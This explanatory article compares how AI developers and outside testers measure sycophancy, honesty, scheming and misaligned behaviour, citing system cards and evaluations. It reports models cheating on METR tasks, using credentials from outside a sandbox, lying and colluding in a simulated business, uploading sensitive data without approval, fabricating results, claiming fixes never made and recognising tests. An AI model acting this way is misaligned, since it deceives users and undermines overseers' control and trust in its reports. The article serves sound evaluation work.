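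Anthropic has defined honesty more broadly. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, honesty includes asserting only what the model believes, expressing the right amount of uncertainty, and not creating false impressions, even through framing. Because the first part refers to belief, a sincere mistake is not dishonest by this definition. The card's honesty tests also cover whether a model gives in under pressure, which many researchers would score as sycophancy. The abstract of the card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, lists honesty tests separately from an alignment assessment that includes sycophancy.

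Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* measures sycophancy in two ways, with a set of sycophancy prompts and with an automated auditor. The later card for Claude Sonnet 5 also reports on the opposite fault, where a response is excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising, which Anthropic calls being a "wet blanket". Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more of a wet blanket. Reporting both is good practice, because a model could get a good sycophancy score by being harsh.

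OpenAI released its first public sycophancy evaluations with GPT-5 in 2025. But no heading in the first nine chapters of the GPT-6 Astra card mentions sycophancy, so readers can't use those headings to find a result to compare with Anthropic's.

The table compares four measures, the last of which comes from real use.

| Measure | Source | What counts | Prompts | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Bowman and colleagues | Mostly disproportionate agreeableness and praise | About 250 seeds, acted out by an AI auditor | Average score from the judge |
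| Hallucination about people | OpenAI | Any wrong detail in a reply | Questions generated from a public database | Share of replies |
| Scheming | OpenAI | Misaligned actions and lies about them | 13 simulated tasks | Share of 100 runs, averaged over tasks |
| Objectionable actions by GPT-5.6 Sol | Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* | Anything a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to | Real coding tasks from OpenAI's staff | Share of tasks |

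Both companies also publish documents about how their models should behave. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, describes how OpenAI rebuilt its Model Spec around five values, one of which is "Be honest and transparent". He contrasts its rules of action with the emphasis on character in Anthropic's equivalent, the Claude Constitution. To turn a value like "Be honest and transparent" into a rubric, someone has to decide, for example, whether a model that reports finishing a job but doesn't mention a failed test has been transparent.

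Some published results combine several behaviours into one measure. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5, it reported that the model's level of "misaligned behavior" was low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. This measure includes both deception by the model and cooperation with people who want to misuse it. Two models could therefore have the same level even if one deceived more and the other was easier to misuse.

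Different honesty tests can also give very different impressions of one model. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), the system card gives Claude Fable 5 a dishonest-summary rate of 4.6% when it reports on its coding work, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. But *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that the same model lied and colluded in a simulated business, although it refused to commit insurance fraud. It seemed to know it was in a simulation, and reasoned at one point that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. So the results don't contradict each other, but "honest" would be a poor description of the model without specifying the setting.

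Readers may not know which model a score describes. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. When Fable blocks a request, Anthropic answers it with the older Opus 4.8 if it is about cybersecurity and with Opus 5 if it is about biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Users can learn little about those replies from a score for the underlying model.

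### Outside testers and shared tools

An outside group that tests several companies' models can use the same rubric and judge for all of them, and it has no model of its own to promote. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research each have a section in both the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card and the GPT-6 Astra card. The institute also tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release, as did the nonprofit evaluator METR and a group called Frontier Design.

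Outside testers still depend on the access a company gives them. Thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* notes that METR received an early version of Claude 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released, so METR's findings apply only approximately to the model that customers use. If testers get an early version from one company and the final version from another, even an identical procedure won't give a fair comparison.

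METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on a single scoring rule. METR gives models more than 100 coding tasks and estimates the length of task they can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules or exploited loopholes more than any public model METR had tested. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, as it normally does, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Transformer reports that METR did not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. The test was meant to measure capability, but the model's propensity to cheat made the result unusable.

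Shared software removes some other differences between laboratories. Anthropic has released two open tools, Petri and Bloom. Petri uses much the same method as Anthropic's half of the joint exercise, with one AI model probing another and a judge scoring the transcripts. Bloom starts from a written description of a behaviour, generates scenarios that might bring it out, and measures how often it occurs. With either tool, two laboratories can use the same rubric and code, and outsiders can inspect both. But the laboratories also have to agree on the seeds, the auditor and the judge, and sharing a tool does not improve a poor rubric.

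OpenAI drew a similar lesson and thought more standard software for running evaluations would have made the joint exercise easier. Bowman and colleagues expect close coordination between companies to remain a small part of their work, because it requires a lot of organising and expertise in unfamiliar models. They see publishing the test materials as more scalable. *GPT 5.5*, thezvi's review of an earlier OpenAI card, proposes that every laboratory run every test that any of them runs. That would give readers a full table of scores, but each developer would still be testing rivals' models, which it has less experience setting up.

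The international network's guidance for government evaluators doesn't fill the gap, since it excludes tests of propensities.

### Tests and real use

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which weakens all these tests. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, and thezvi quotes a similar finding for GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-6 Astra card that such recognition limits what its alignment results show.

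This complicates comparisons even between models from one company. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model from reaching anything outside it. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The rate might have fallen partly because the later models were better at recognising tests. However, Claude Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion of being tested less often than Mythos 5.2 and scored almost the same (3.3%), which suggests that most of the improvement has another cause.

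Companies can also test models on real conversations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used a method called deployment simulation, which takes real conversations with an earlier model and has the new model reply instead. This avoids contrived scenarios, but it can't show how people would have reacted to the new model, because their messages were responses to the old one. In 0.251% of coding tasks, the new model did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service or making up research results.

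A rate of 0.251% is about one task in 400, so someone who gave the model 20 tasks a day would run into this about every 20 days. A higher scheming rate in a stress test does not mean that the test exaggerates. OpenAI designed its scheming tasks to be difficult, and they measure how a model behaves when temptation is strong, while the 0.251% also depends on how rarely OpenAI's staff create such situations. Customers who use the model for different work could see a different rate.

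If the grader wrongly flagged one acceptable task in 1,000, false alarms would make up about 40% of the 0.251%. OpenAI suspected a similar problem when it compared GPT-5.5 with its predecessor on a sample designed to resemble real traffic. GPT-5.5 gave overconfident answers and pretended to be human more often, but was less likely to fabricate tool results or present partial answers as complete. According to thezvi, OpenAI thought the grader might have raised more false alarms for one model than for the other, and planned to investigate.

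Anthropic has reported sycophancy in 18% of real conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those without pushback. The 18% figure is more comparable to results from a benchmark like SycEval, in which the simulated user always objects. If users pushed back in a fifth of conversations, the overall rate would be 0.2 × 18% + 0.8 × 9%, or 10.8%. Pushback may not be the cause of the higher rate, since people may object more often in conversations about, for example, quarrels or personal decisions, where a model might be more likely to flatter them anyway.

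Reports from users are weaker evidence of how often a behaviour occurs. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, collected nearly 700 incidents of apparent scheming that people had posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026, according to Common Dreams' *'Caught Red-Handed'* (2026). Some users described agents that invented data or claimed to have fixed faults they hadn't touched. Reported incidents rose nearly fivefold over the period, but nobody knows how many conversations they came from, so the rise could reflect more people using agents or posting about them. The posts are more useful for finding behaviours to test. An evaluator could build a scenario around the falsely reported fix and run it on every company's models.
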